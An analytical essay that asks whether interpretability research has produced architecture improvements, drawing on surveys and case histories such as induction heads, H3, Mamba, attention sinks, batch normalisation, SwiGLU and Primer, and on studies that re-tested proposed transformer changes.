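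The reported satisfaction is also open to doubt. Fifteen respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. A false explanation that confirms what a developer already believes can feel as helpful as a true one. Thirteen respondents also had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work.

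Researchers are more confident in their own papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on interpretability and explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 76% as claiming to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or improving its performance, but only 11% as reporting a study with users. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The review did not assess whether the papers' claims are true, and a method that helps in a paper's own experiment may never help with anyone else's model.

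### Compared with other uses of the effort

One respondent to Mosbach and colleagues' survey objected that it asked whether analysis was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. The gap is serious because almost any competent research is somewhat useful.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate different kinds of research on the same scale, though for a different purpose. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security, and 53 took part. Each participant rated only areas they knew, on two questions: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings by multiplying the two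 average scores.

Testing interpretability methods and applying them to real problems ranked 13th, and the raters largely agreed about it. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a network represent and how they interact, ranked 60th, with some of the strongest disagreement in the survey. At most eight people rated each area, so one different rating could have moved either by several places. Still, the ranking suggests that specialists expect more from applying interpretability than from feature and circuit analysis. But it covers only safety and security research, so it doesn't show whether a month of analysis would improve a model more than a month of unguided search or a larger training run.

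## Architecture changes that began with an analysis

The four case histories below are among Potts's examples of improvements. Potts picked them because they worked, so they can't show how often an analysis fails to produce an improvement. They are still useful for checking whether the explanation came before the change, whether anyone tested what the explanation contributed, and whether the change remained in later models.

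### An image network with gaps in its filters

The oldest of these cases concerns AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture and records how strongly each one matches at each spot. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that without an understanding of these networks, building better ones "is reduced to trial-and-error". Orgad and colleagues make a similar complaint today. To see what a network had learned, Zeiler and Fergus fed it a photograph, kept the activity of one unit, set the rest of its layer to zero and traced the signal back through the layers to the pixels. This produced a rough picture of the pattern that activated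 the unit. The photographs that most activated one unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

In AlexNet, the first layer's filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a system samples a picture at points too far apart, as when a striped shirt shimmers on television. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4 pixels, so they cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 pixels square to 7. The reconstructions became cleaner, and the top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

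The explanation clearly came first, but it is harder to say how much of the gain came from it, because Zeiler and Fergus changed the stride and the filter size together without testing them separately. Their network also had denser connections than AlexNet in three later layers. When they made those three layers wider, a change not based on any reconstruction, the error fell by another half a point. Still, even a rough diagnosis can be useful when training is slow, and each of their runs took about 12 days on a single graphics card, while inspecting the filters took far less time once the tool existed.

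The diagnosis also depended on judgement, and someone else might have looked at the same filters and made a different change. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) lists this subjectivity as a major limitation of the approach, since researchers usually interpret the pictures by eye.

Other teams beat the result in the 2013 contest. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into separate patches, often 16 pixels wide. That amounts to a stride of 16, four times the stride that Zeiler and Fergus blamed, so their fix worked well for one kind of network but isn't a general rule.

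### How a transformer copies from earlier text

The longest chain from analysis to design starts with researchers who weren't trying to fix anything. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied how transformers use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part.

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It scores the query against the key of each token so far, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

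$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. Now take the text "Rosa 7 Ivan 2 Mei 5 Ivan". Anyone who spots the pattern expects 2 next. Two heads in different layers can produce that answer:

1. The earlier head attends from every token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The list of numbers at "2" now also records that "Ivan" came before it.
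2. At the last "Ivan", the later head's query matches any key that records "Ivan" as the previous token. Only the key at "2" does, so most of the weight goes there.
3. The later head copies the value at "2", which makes 2 a more probable next token.

The later head is called an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the task takes two layers because "2" and the last "Ivan" share no information until the earlier head moves some between positions. The particular names and numbers don't matter, so the two heads can continue a pattern that never occurred in the training data.

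Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed at the same point that the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, and in small models, switching the heads off removed much of that ability. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported direct tests in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Disabling a small share of the induction heads made the models worse at finding patterns in a prompt.

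### Recall as a target for new designs

Attention is expensive on long texts, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones and has to store their keys and values. A state space model is a cheaper alternative. It keeps a summary $x$ of fixed size and updates it with each new token $u$ to produce an output $y$:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

In 2022, state space models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used copying tasks from the induction-head research to find out why. One task was to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the text. Small transformers scored 100%, while two existing kinds of state space model scored 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what follows a particular event, and comparing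 tokens in different places.

They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens, and another can hold information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies their outputs by other signals computed from the input, which lets it compare tokens. H3 scored 100% on the same task. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, also describes the design as a response to a concrete diagnosis.

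Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. On web text, the better of the two older state space models had a perplexity of 24.0 and a transformer had 20.6. H3 closed most of that gap, with a perplexity of 21.0.

Fu and colleagues then tried a hybrid with two ordinary attention layers and H3 for the rest. It reached 19.6 and beat the transformer, a result they called surprising and had not predicted from their analysis. But the older state space model with two attention layers reached 19.8, so H3's careful design improved the hybrid by only 0.2 points.

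The diagnosis was also incomplete. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that gated convolutions, the family of designs that includes H3, still trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recall. These tokens completed a pair already seen in the text but rare in training, such as a surname the second time a full name appears. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

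Earlier tests had missed the problem because they required only one item per text, at a fixed place and from a small vocabulary. Suppose the example above continues with a second name: "Rosa 7 Ivan 2 Mei 5 Ivan Rosa". The model should predict 2 after the second "Ivan" and 7 after the second "Rosa". The first answer is three places back and the other is six. A convolution gives each distance a fixed weight, whatever the tokens are, so a filter that reaches three places back finds 2 for Ivan but "Mei" for Rosa.

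A wide enough model can cover many distances at once. In the experiments, though, the width of gated convolutions had to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, while attention worked with the same width at every length.

Arora and colleagues then tested the diagnosis directly, which is rare in these histories. They added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model. One version applied attention only to tokens that had already occurred in the text, where recall might help. A control version applied it to random tokens. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

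| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Gated convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention on random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| With attention on repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention on repeated tokens closed 94% of the overall gap, while attention on random tokens made the model worse. In models less than half the size, random attention helped, but much less than attention on repeated tokens. This is strong evidence that recall was the problem.

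The version with three plain attention layers, in the last row, beat every other version, including the transformer. At this text length, it needed hardly any more computation than the selective versions. An engineer with no theory of recall could have added those layers, and Fu and colleagues had already done something similar, so it is hard to credit the diagnosis with the best design. The diagnosis did explain why hybrids work, and it suggested a version that needs less computation on long texts, where full attention requires a lot.

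*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), which appeared the same month as *Zoology*, started from the same kind of task but took a different approach. Gu and Dao also thought the explanation behind H3 was insufficient. They argued that multiplying signals together can't adjust for varying distances between tokens. They tested this with selective copying, in which a model must remember certain tokens scattered at random among filler, and H3 got 57% right.

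Gu and Dao made $B$, $C$ and the size of each update depend on the current token, so that the summary could take in some tokens and ignore others. When they replaced the original layer in H3's design with this selective one, accuracy rose from 57% to 99.7%. The same swap in Mamba's own design, with everything else unchanged, cut perplexity on real text from 10.5 to 8.7, which is a cleaner test than most of the changes in these histories have had.

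From the analysis, Gu and Dao knew what to change, but they also had to make the changed model fast to train. They call the idea "quite natural" and say that earlier researchers had avoided it because it ruled out the fast way of training these models. Much of their work went into an algorithm that made training fast again. Recurrent networks had used gates that depend on the input since the 1990s, so somebody might well have arrived at the idea without the copying tasks.

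Mamba solved an induction-head task perfectly on texts of a million tokens, but the vocabulary had only 16 tokens, and Mamba did much worse on real documents. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1.3 billion parameters. The transformer's overall perplexity was only slightly lower than Mamba's (7.26 against 7.48), but when extracting facts from regulatory documents, the transformer got 73% right and Mamba 13%.

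They also proved that a model with a running summary can recall everything in a text only if the summary grows in proportion to the text. So they aimed for a better trade-off between recall and summary size. Their model, Based, combines an approximate form of attention over the whole text, which fits in a fixed-size summary, with exact attention over the last 64 tokens. It scored 24% on the documents, almost double Mamba's result but far below the transformer's. It generated text about 24 times as fast as the transformer.

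Tests of Based's parts give the analysis mixed support. In a smaller version, removing the 64-token window raised perplexity from 8.65 to 8.91 but barely changed the document score, from 11.7% to 10.2%. Removing the short convolutions, a component that other researchers had found by automated search, cut that score to 2.4%. Removing a decay term that fades out older information cut it to 1.7%, although the recall analysis gives no obvious reason to include one. These scores are noisy, and one version with a smaller summary did slightly better than the standard one, but the last two drops are probably too large to be noise.

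The design that survived at scale is the hybrid, which combines layers that keep a running summary with layers of full attention. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes the layers of several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B has three running-summary layers for each full-attention layer. IBM's Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine, all of a type descended from Mamba. Developers choose hybrids largely to save computation on long texts.

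Later research also supports the diagnosis. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) finds that long-range recall in hybrids depends disproportionately on the few attention layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) adds that the non-attention layers learn to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back so slowly that much longer training is unlikely to make up the difference. These layers still contribute by building the query that the attention layers use. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how they do this, which could help developers decide which layers they can safely remove.

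### Attention that piles up on useless tokens

The softmax function also causes a problem. It makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so the head has to put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across this while trying to keep chatbots running through very long conversations. The obvious way to save memory is to store keys and values for recent tokens only. When they did this with Llama-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, its perplexity on a long book was 5,158, compared with 5.40 when they also kept the book's first four tokens.

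They looked at the attention weights in a smaller Llama model and saw that almost every layer put a great deal of weight on the first token, whatever it was. They named such tokens attention sinks. Deleting a sink does so much damage because it raises the weights on all the other tokens. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 6 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, the first token receives 80% of the weight and each of the others 0.2%. Without the first token, each of the others receives 1%, five times as much as before, so the later layers get an input unlike anything in training.

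Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first four tokens mattered for their meaning or their position by replacing them all with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the real words, so position mattered rather than meaning, probably because every later token can attend to the first few. Their fix, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens along with the recent ones. It needs no retraining and stayed stable over 4 million tokens, though the model still can't access the tokens in between.

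Someone could have found this fix by trial and error, since each attempt requires no training. The explanation was more useful for the next step, because it implied that a model with a dedicated place for spare attention wouldn't need to keep four tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training 160-million-parameter models. When every training text began with the same extra learnable token, keeping that one token was enough. They also tried adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the attention weights sum to less than one, but that model still needed several initial tokens.

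OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a version of the idea. Each attention head has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the head put little weight on every token.

Something similar happens in vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large models turned some patches of plain background into outliers with unusually strong internal activity. These patches had lost much of the information about their own part of the image and instead carried information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models were using the patches as storage, so they added a few blank tokens, called registers, for that purpose. The outliers disappeared from the image patches. Labelling accuracy hardly changed, but methods that locate objects from a model's internal activity improved a good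 deal. Meta kept the registers in its 2025 image model, DINOv3.

Alibaba's Qwen team reached a cure for attention sinks mainly by search. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of a transformer with gates in different places. A gate multiplies a signal by numbers that the model computes from the current token, in most variants between 0 and 1:

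$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

In the best variant, $Y$ is the output of attention, $X$ is the layer's input, $W_\theta$ holds the gate's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this gate cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads cut it only to 5.95, so the gain didn't come just from making the model bigger. The gate also reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

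After getting the result, Qiu and colleagues credited the gate with adding a non-linear step between two linear ones, and with shutting off a head's output when that output isn't useful for the current token. The second effect gives the model an alternative to putting excess attention on the first token. But the gate changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison whether removing the attention sinks improved the predictions.

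Part of the gate's benefit is steadier training. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model, perplexity rose from 7.4 to 9.2 without the gate but stayed at about 7.3 with it. In their longest runs, on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate improved perplexity by only 0.05 points, though other runs showed larger gains. Alibaba has since built the gate into its Qwen3-Next models. Work on attention sinks continues with *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), which examines sinks and the outliers that accompany them in hybrid models.

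### Telling a model where each token is

Attention by itself ignores word order, so shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the output of a single attention layer. Early transformers therefore added a list of numbers for each absolute position (first, second, third and so on).

This scheme has two limits. A model that learns a separate list for each position and trains on texts of 2,048 tokens has no list for position 2,049. It must also learn from examples that two words three places apart relate in the same way at the start of a text as in the middle.

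Rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the requirement that position should affect the score between a query and a key only through the distance between them. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. For a query at position $m$, a key at position $n$ and a pair that turns by $\theta$ per token,

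$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k) = q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

where $R$ stands for rotation. Moving both tokens along by the same amount turns both pairs equally and leaves the score unchanged. The reasoning came before the design, but it was mostly mathematics about what an encoding ought to do. It owed little to the study of any trained model's failures, so it counts as interpretability only under Potts's broad definition.

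Models with rotary encoding also do poorly on texts longer than those in training, according to research cited by Xiao and colleagues. An alternative called ALiBi lowers the score between two tokens more the farther apart they are. It worked better, but it failed on far longer texts in the team's own tests.

A closer analysis of the problem led to a better fix. Over a training text of 2,048 tokens, the slowest-rotating pairs complete only a small part of a full turn. On a text of 8,192 tokens, they reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's attention scores can go badly wrong. In 2023 Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed position interpolation, which in this example divides every position by 4. Position 6,000 becomes 1,500, and all the angles stay within the range covered in training.

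Chen's team compared interpolation with the usual alternative, fine-tuning on longer texts without changing the positions. Fine-tuning alone extended the usable length from 2,048 to only 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 training steps, while interpolation reached 32,768 within 1,000 steps. This is among the best baseline comparisons in these histories. Still, a hobbyist known online as kaiokendev posted the same idea at almost the same time, so the field would probably have had it within weeks without Chen's team.

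Interpolation has a drawback that led to another round of diagnosis. It places neighbouring tokens only a quarter of a step apart, which blurs the fast pairs that distinguish one neighbour from the next. YaRN, a variant from later in 2023, leaves the fast pairs unchanged and rescales the slow ones.

Some newer models rely less on rotation. *Shifting Mechanisms* lists Qwen3.5 4B as using a partial form, which rotates only some of the pairs, and Granite-4.0-H 1B as having no positional encoding in its attention layers. Granite can probably do without it because its Mamba-type layers process the tokens in order and so pass information about position to the attention layers.

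## Architecture changes that worked without a correct explanation

Developers have also adopted designs whose inventors had the wrong explanation for them or none at all. The famous cases below date from 2015 to 2021. Like Potts's examples, they include only successes.

### Batch normalisation

At each step of training a neural network, the training algorithm measures the network's error on a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. In 2015, training deep image networks could break down without low learning rates and carefully chosen starting values for the parameters.

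Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, blamed this on what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, but those layers are changing too, so the layer must keep adapting to inputs whose average and spread move. Their method holds both steady. For each unit, it takes the values $x$ across the batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation:

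$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can undo the normalisation where that helps. Suppose four photographs give a unit the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. These become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubles all four values and adds 10, the normalised values stay the same.

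Adding batch normalisation to a leading image classifier let it match its previous best accuracy in 13.3 million training steps instead of 31 million. With a learning rate five times as high and a few other changes, it needed 2.1 million. At that learning rate, the original network's parameters grew too large for the computer to represent.

Ioffe and Szegedy also showed that the inputs to a typical unit in a small network were steadier with batch normalisation. That fitted their explanation but didn't establish that the steadiness caused the faster training.

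In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation by putting the shift back. They added random noise after each batch normalisation layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one with none, even though its layer inputs were less stable than those of either network. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all. So unstable inputs can do harm, but batch normalisation doesn't seem to help by making them stable.

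They also measured shift by comparing each layer's gradient before and after an update to the earlier layers. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have been more alike in networks that used it, but they were often less alike.

*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) argues that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take bigger steps. The paper confirms the smoothing by measurement and proves a version of it for a single added layer. Three other normalisation methods improved training about as much and had a similar smoothing effect, although they made the layer inputs less stable than no normalisation did. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that batch normalisation may help because it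 separates the length of a unit's list of weights from its direction, so training can adjust each on its own. Both explanations could be partly right.

The wrong explanation probably helped Ioffe and Szegedy find batch normalization. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and equal spread. The theory of internal covariate shift gave Ioffe and Szegedy a reason to do the same for every layer. But someone could have tried that without the theory, and Ioffe and Szegedy acknowledge that Gülçehre and Bengio had already used a similar layer in 2013 for a different purpose.

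Ioffe and Szegedy correctly diagnosed why an early version of their method failed, even though they were wrong about why the final version works. In early experiments, they normalised the values separately from the gradient step. The algorithm kept increasing parameters whose effect the normalisation then cancelled, so the parameters grew while the error stayed the same. They fixed this by making normalisation part of the network, so that the gradient took it into account.

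Language models now mostly use a related method called RMS normalisation, which divides each token's list of numbers by its root mean square and doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of the standard transformer. Ioffe and Szegedy had considered normalising within a single example but rejected this because it discards the absolute size of the values.

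### SwiGLU

The feed-forward block of an early transformer multiplies a token's list $x$ by a matrix $W$, replaces negative results with zero (a function called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several replacements, including SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\odot xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

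The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number, so one list acts as a gate on the other. The third matrix, $V$, adds parameters, so Shazeer made the block a third narrower to keep the total the same.

When Shazeer replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, perplexity on a task of filling in missing text fell from 5.35 to 5.13. Most of the improvement came from multiplying $xW$ by $xV$, which scored 5.20 even without Swish. Swish without the multiplication scored 5.38, slightly worse than ReLU. These results don't explain why multiplying helps. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these designs, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

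SwiGLU became standard in model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral without an explanation of why it works. But Shazeer didn't choose the candidates at random. Other researchers had introduced gated units in 2016, and he compared only seven alternatives to ReLU. Because he had a good hunch and a short list, an explanation would have saved him little testing.

### Primer and two routes to a short convolution

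So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) used a much larger search to find Primer, a transformer variant. They represented the transformer as a program made of basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. An evolutionary algorithm then made random changes to copies of the program, trained each copy briefly with a fixed amount of computation, and kept the copies with the lowest perplexity.

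The search by So and colleagues tried about 25,000 programs. Most stopped early, so the average trial took only 1.1 hours. They started from copies of the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length became numerically unstable within five minutes. The search needed no theory of why a change would help, but it depended on a design people had already worked out.

Some of the changes it found were useless or harmful. One multiplied some internal values by −1.12, which made no meaningful difference, and another made queries and keys share parameters, which generally hurt. So and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that two simple ones produced most of the gain. The first was to square the output of ReLU in the feed-forward block. The second was a short convolution, which mixes each query, key and value with those of the two preceding tokens. For the query at position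 $t$,

$$q'_t = w_0\odot q_t + w_1\odot q_{t-1} + w_2\odot q_{t-2}$$

where the $w$'s are learned weights, and keys and values get the same treatment.

With 537 million parameters, Primer matched an existing transformer, T5, using 4.2 times less computation. Against a stronger baseline that already had SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, it halved the computation, saving about 8,200 chip-hours per training run. By a rough calculation, the search took 30,000 chip-hours, including retraining the best 100 programs, so four such runs would save more than the search used. This is an unusually good result for search, possible because each trial was small and perplexity gave a clear score.

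Designers also reached the short convolution by reasoning about recall, as Fu and colleagues did with the part of H3 that records recent tokens. *Test-time regression* (2025) explains why a short convolution helps with recall. In the earlier example of Rosa and Ivan, a transformer needs an extra layer to link "Ivan" with the 2 that follows, but a short convolution can combine neighbouring tokens directly, so one layer is enough. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) derives a similar change from induction heads, mixing neighbouring keys and values.

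*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba fails to learn a simple recall task without its short convolution. But Mamba brings the answer directly to the position of the repeated name, whereas a transformer stores the name at the number that follows it. The reasoning about induction heads therefore pointed to a useful component, even though Mamba doesn't use it the way that reasoning predicted.

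Primer came out in September 2021 and H3 in December 2022, so the field didn't need the recall analysis to discover the short convolution. Any contribution from the analysis must lie in where or how people used the design. It may have brought the convolution to state space models sooner, since Primer's search started with transformers and wasn't directed toward them. Primer's contribution was mostly the time it saved, because without it researchers would probably have had a similar component about 15 months later. The two routes may not have been fully independent, since the H3 team could have read about Primer.

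The later history suggests that an explanation can also help people rediscover or trust a design. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who wrote *Physics of Language Models*, developed a version of the design called Canon layers in 2025, drawing on Mamba and small artificial tasks that test skills such as multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu learned of Primer only after releasing the work. In later experiments, 8-billion-parameter transformers with Canon layers and less rotary encoding matched the ordinary model's best score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with about 30% less training data. Two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions. It isn't clear whether the explanation or only the results persuaded their developers.

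Squared ReLU has had a more mixed record. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 uses it, but *Training nGPT* (2026) finds that SwiGLU reduces the training loss by a further 1% in a variant of that design. That could speed up pretraining by 20–25%, though each step takes up to 5% longer. Zhao and colleagues found squared ReLU slightly better than SwiGLU, but the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of changes tested.

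### Re-testing the published changes

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the transformer, but developers had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of the proposed changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They started with a 223-million-parameter transformer and used the same training settings for nearly every version. Where possible, they also kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation the same. They pretrained each version, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version separately to translate English into German.

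Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. The exceptions were mostly of three kinds:

- small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMS normalisation
- changes that added parameters or made the model slower
- changes that researchers had developed in the same codebase

The table gives some of the pretraining losses, where lower is better.

| Version | Idea or origin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Baseline | 1.838 |
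| Switch Transformer | Five times as many parameters, only some active at once | 1.758 |
| SwiGLU | No explanation offered | 1.789 |
| RMS normalisation | Alternative to the usual normalisation | 1.821 |
| Evolved Transformer | Automated search | 1.863 |
| Transparent attention | Extra connections to help gradients reach early layers | 1.874 |
| Universal Transformer | Repeated use of one layer to refine each token | 2.053 |
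| Fixup | Rescaled starting values to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding | 2.067 |

Narang and colleagues considered whether they had implemented the changes badly. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 other settings for the Universal Transformer, but none matched the baseline. They did this for only one method, so bad settings could still explain some of the other failures.

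A plausible rationale was not enough to make a change work. Fixup and transparent attention both did worse than the baseline, although there were sensible explanations of how they would help training. SwiGLU, which was proposed without an explanation, did better than the baseline. But the Evolved Transformer, which was found by search, also did worse, so the study doesn't show that search finds better changes than reasoning does.

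It is also weak evidence about the value of diagnosis, because many of the rationales described what a change should do without first establishing that the ordinary transformer had the problem. A method for preventing exploding gradients may work as intended and still not help a model whose gradients are already under control. Some changes also had goals other than reducing loss. The Funnel Transformer, for example, used about a sixth of the computation, so a somewhat higher loss doesn't make it a failure.

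The exception for changes developed in the same codebase is also a reason for caution about the successes. Shazeer had developed SwiGLU with the same T5 model and training task and was one of Narang's co-authors, so this test was not fully independent evidence for SwiGLU. Its later use in many other models does provide independent evidence.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with about 20 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two were clearly better than the baseline after correcting for multiple comparisons, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, is a version of softmax that gives weakly matching tokens a weight of exactly zero. It raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. Its inventors reported that it eliminates attention sinks, so here a change that addresses a known problem did well. Like Softpick, sigmoid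 attention doesn't require attention weights to sum to one, but it lowered the score by 16 points.

The other changes may be better than the corrected test suggested. All seven promising changes that completed training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline at that size. Apart from Softpick, they were four single changes and two combinations, none of which had passed the corrected test. But the baseline was trained only once at that size, and an unlucky run would have made all seven look better than they were.

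### Explanations that come later

Even when people find a design without an explanation, a later explanation may help them extend or simplify it. These cases give this argument for analysis some support, though less than one might expect.

For batch normalisation, the better explanation seems to have contributed little to the methods that followed. Layer normalisation, the predecessor of the RMS version used in language models, appeared in 2016, two years before Santurkar and colleagues published their experiment. The wrong explanation also led to further work. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) set out to reduce internal covariate shift without relying on batches. Avoiding batches also removed a limitation, since batch normalisation can't train on one example at a time.

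An explanation of why SwiGLU works came six years after its introduction. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified two-layer network with a ReLU gate. Training such a network is slow when the error falls much faster in some directions than in others. They proved that gating makes these rates more equal, and found in experiments that gating speeds up learning but barely changes the gap between training and test performance. Developers can use this to judge what kind of benefit to expect, but it hasn't yet led to a better gate.

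A narrower analysis did lead to a new design. *PowLU* (2026) notes that SwiGLU's output can grow roughly with the square of a large input, which produces extreme values and can make training unstable. Its replacement, also called PowLU, grows more slowly and produces fewer extreme values. Its results are competitive with SwiGLU's, so the gain is mainly in stability.

So and colleagues noticed that a ReLU gate becomes squared ReLU if its two matrices are identical. They believed that squared ReLU kept the benefits of gating without the extra matrix. The nGPT result suggests that this simplification can lose something in larger models.

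The short convolution best supports the reply. Gated linear attention is a simple design that keeps a running summary of its input. With Canon layers added, it matched the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, at up to 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the elaborate machinery may only have been mixing neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly with less than 0.2% extra parameters. If that holds in still larger models, developers can drop the machinery and keep the convolution, though these designs would still need attention layers for reliable recall.

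## Failures that analysis found and later models lost

Sometimes researchers explain a failure and propose a fix, and then newer models don't have the failure even though their developers never applied the fix. Proponents of scaling take such cases as evidence that the explanation was wasted effort. Whether it was depends on what the newer models had that the older ones lacked, which was often something other than size.

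### Shortcuts in sentence inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it should have been right about a third of the time, but it scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI.

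The workers had left clues in their wording. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or described everyone as sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models separately on the examples that the simple classifier got right (the easy part) and those it got wrong (the hard part). The best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part.

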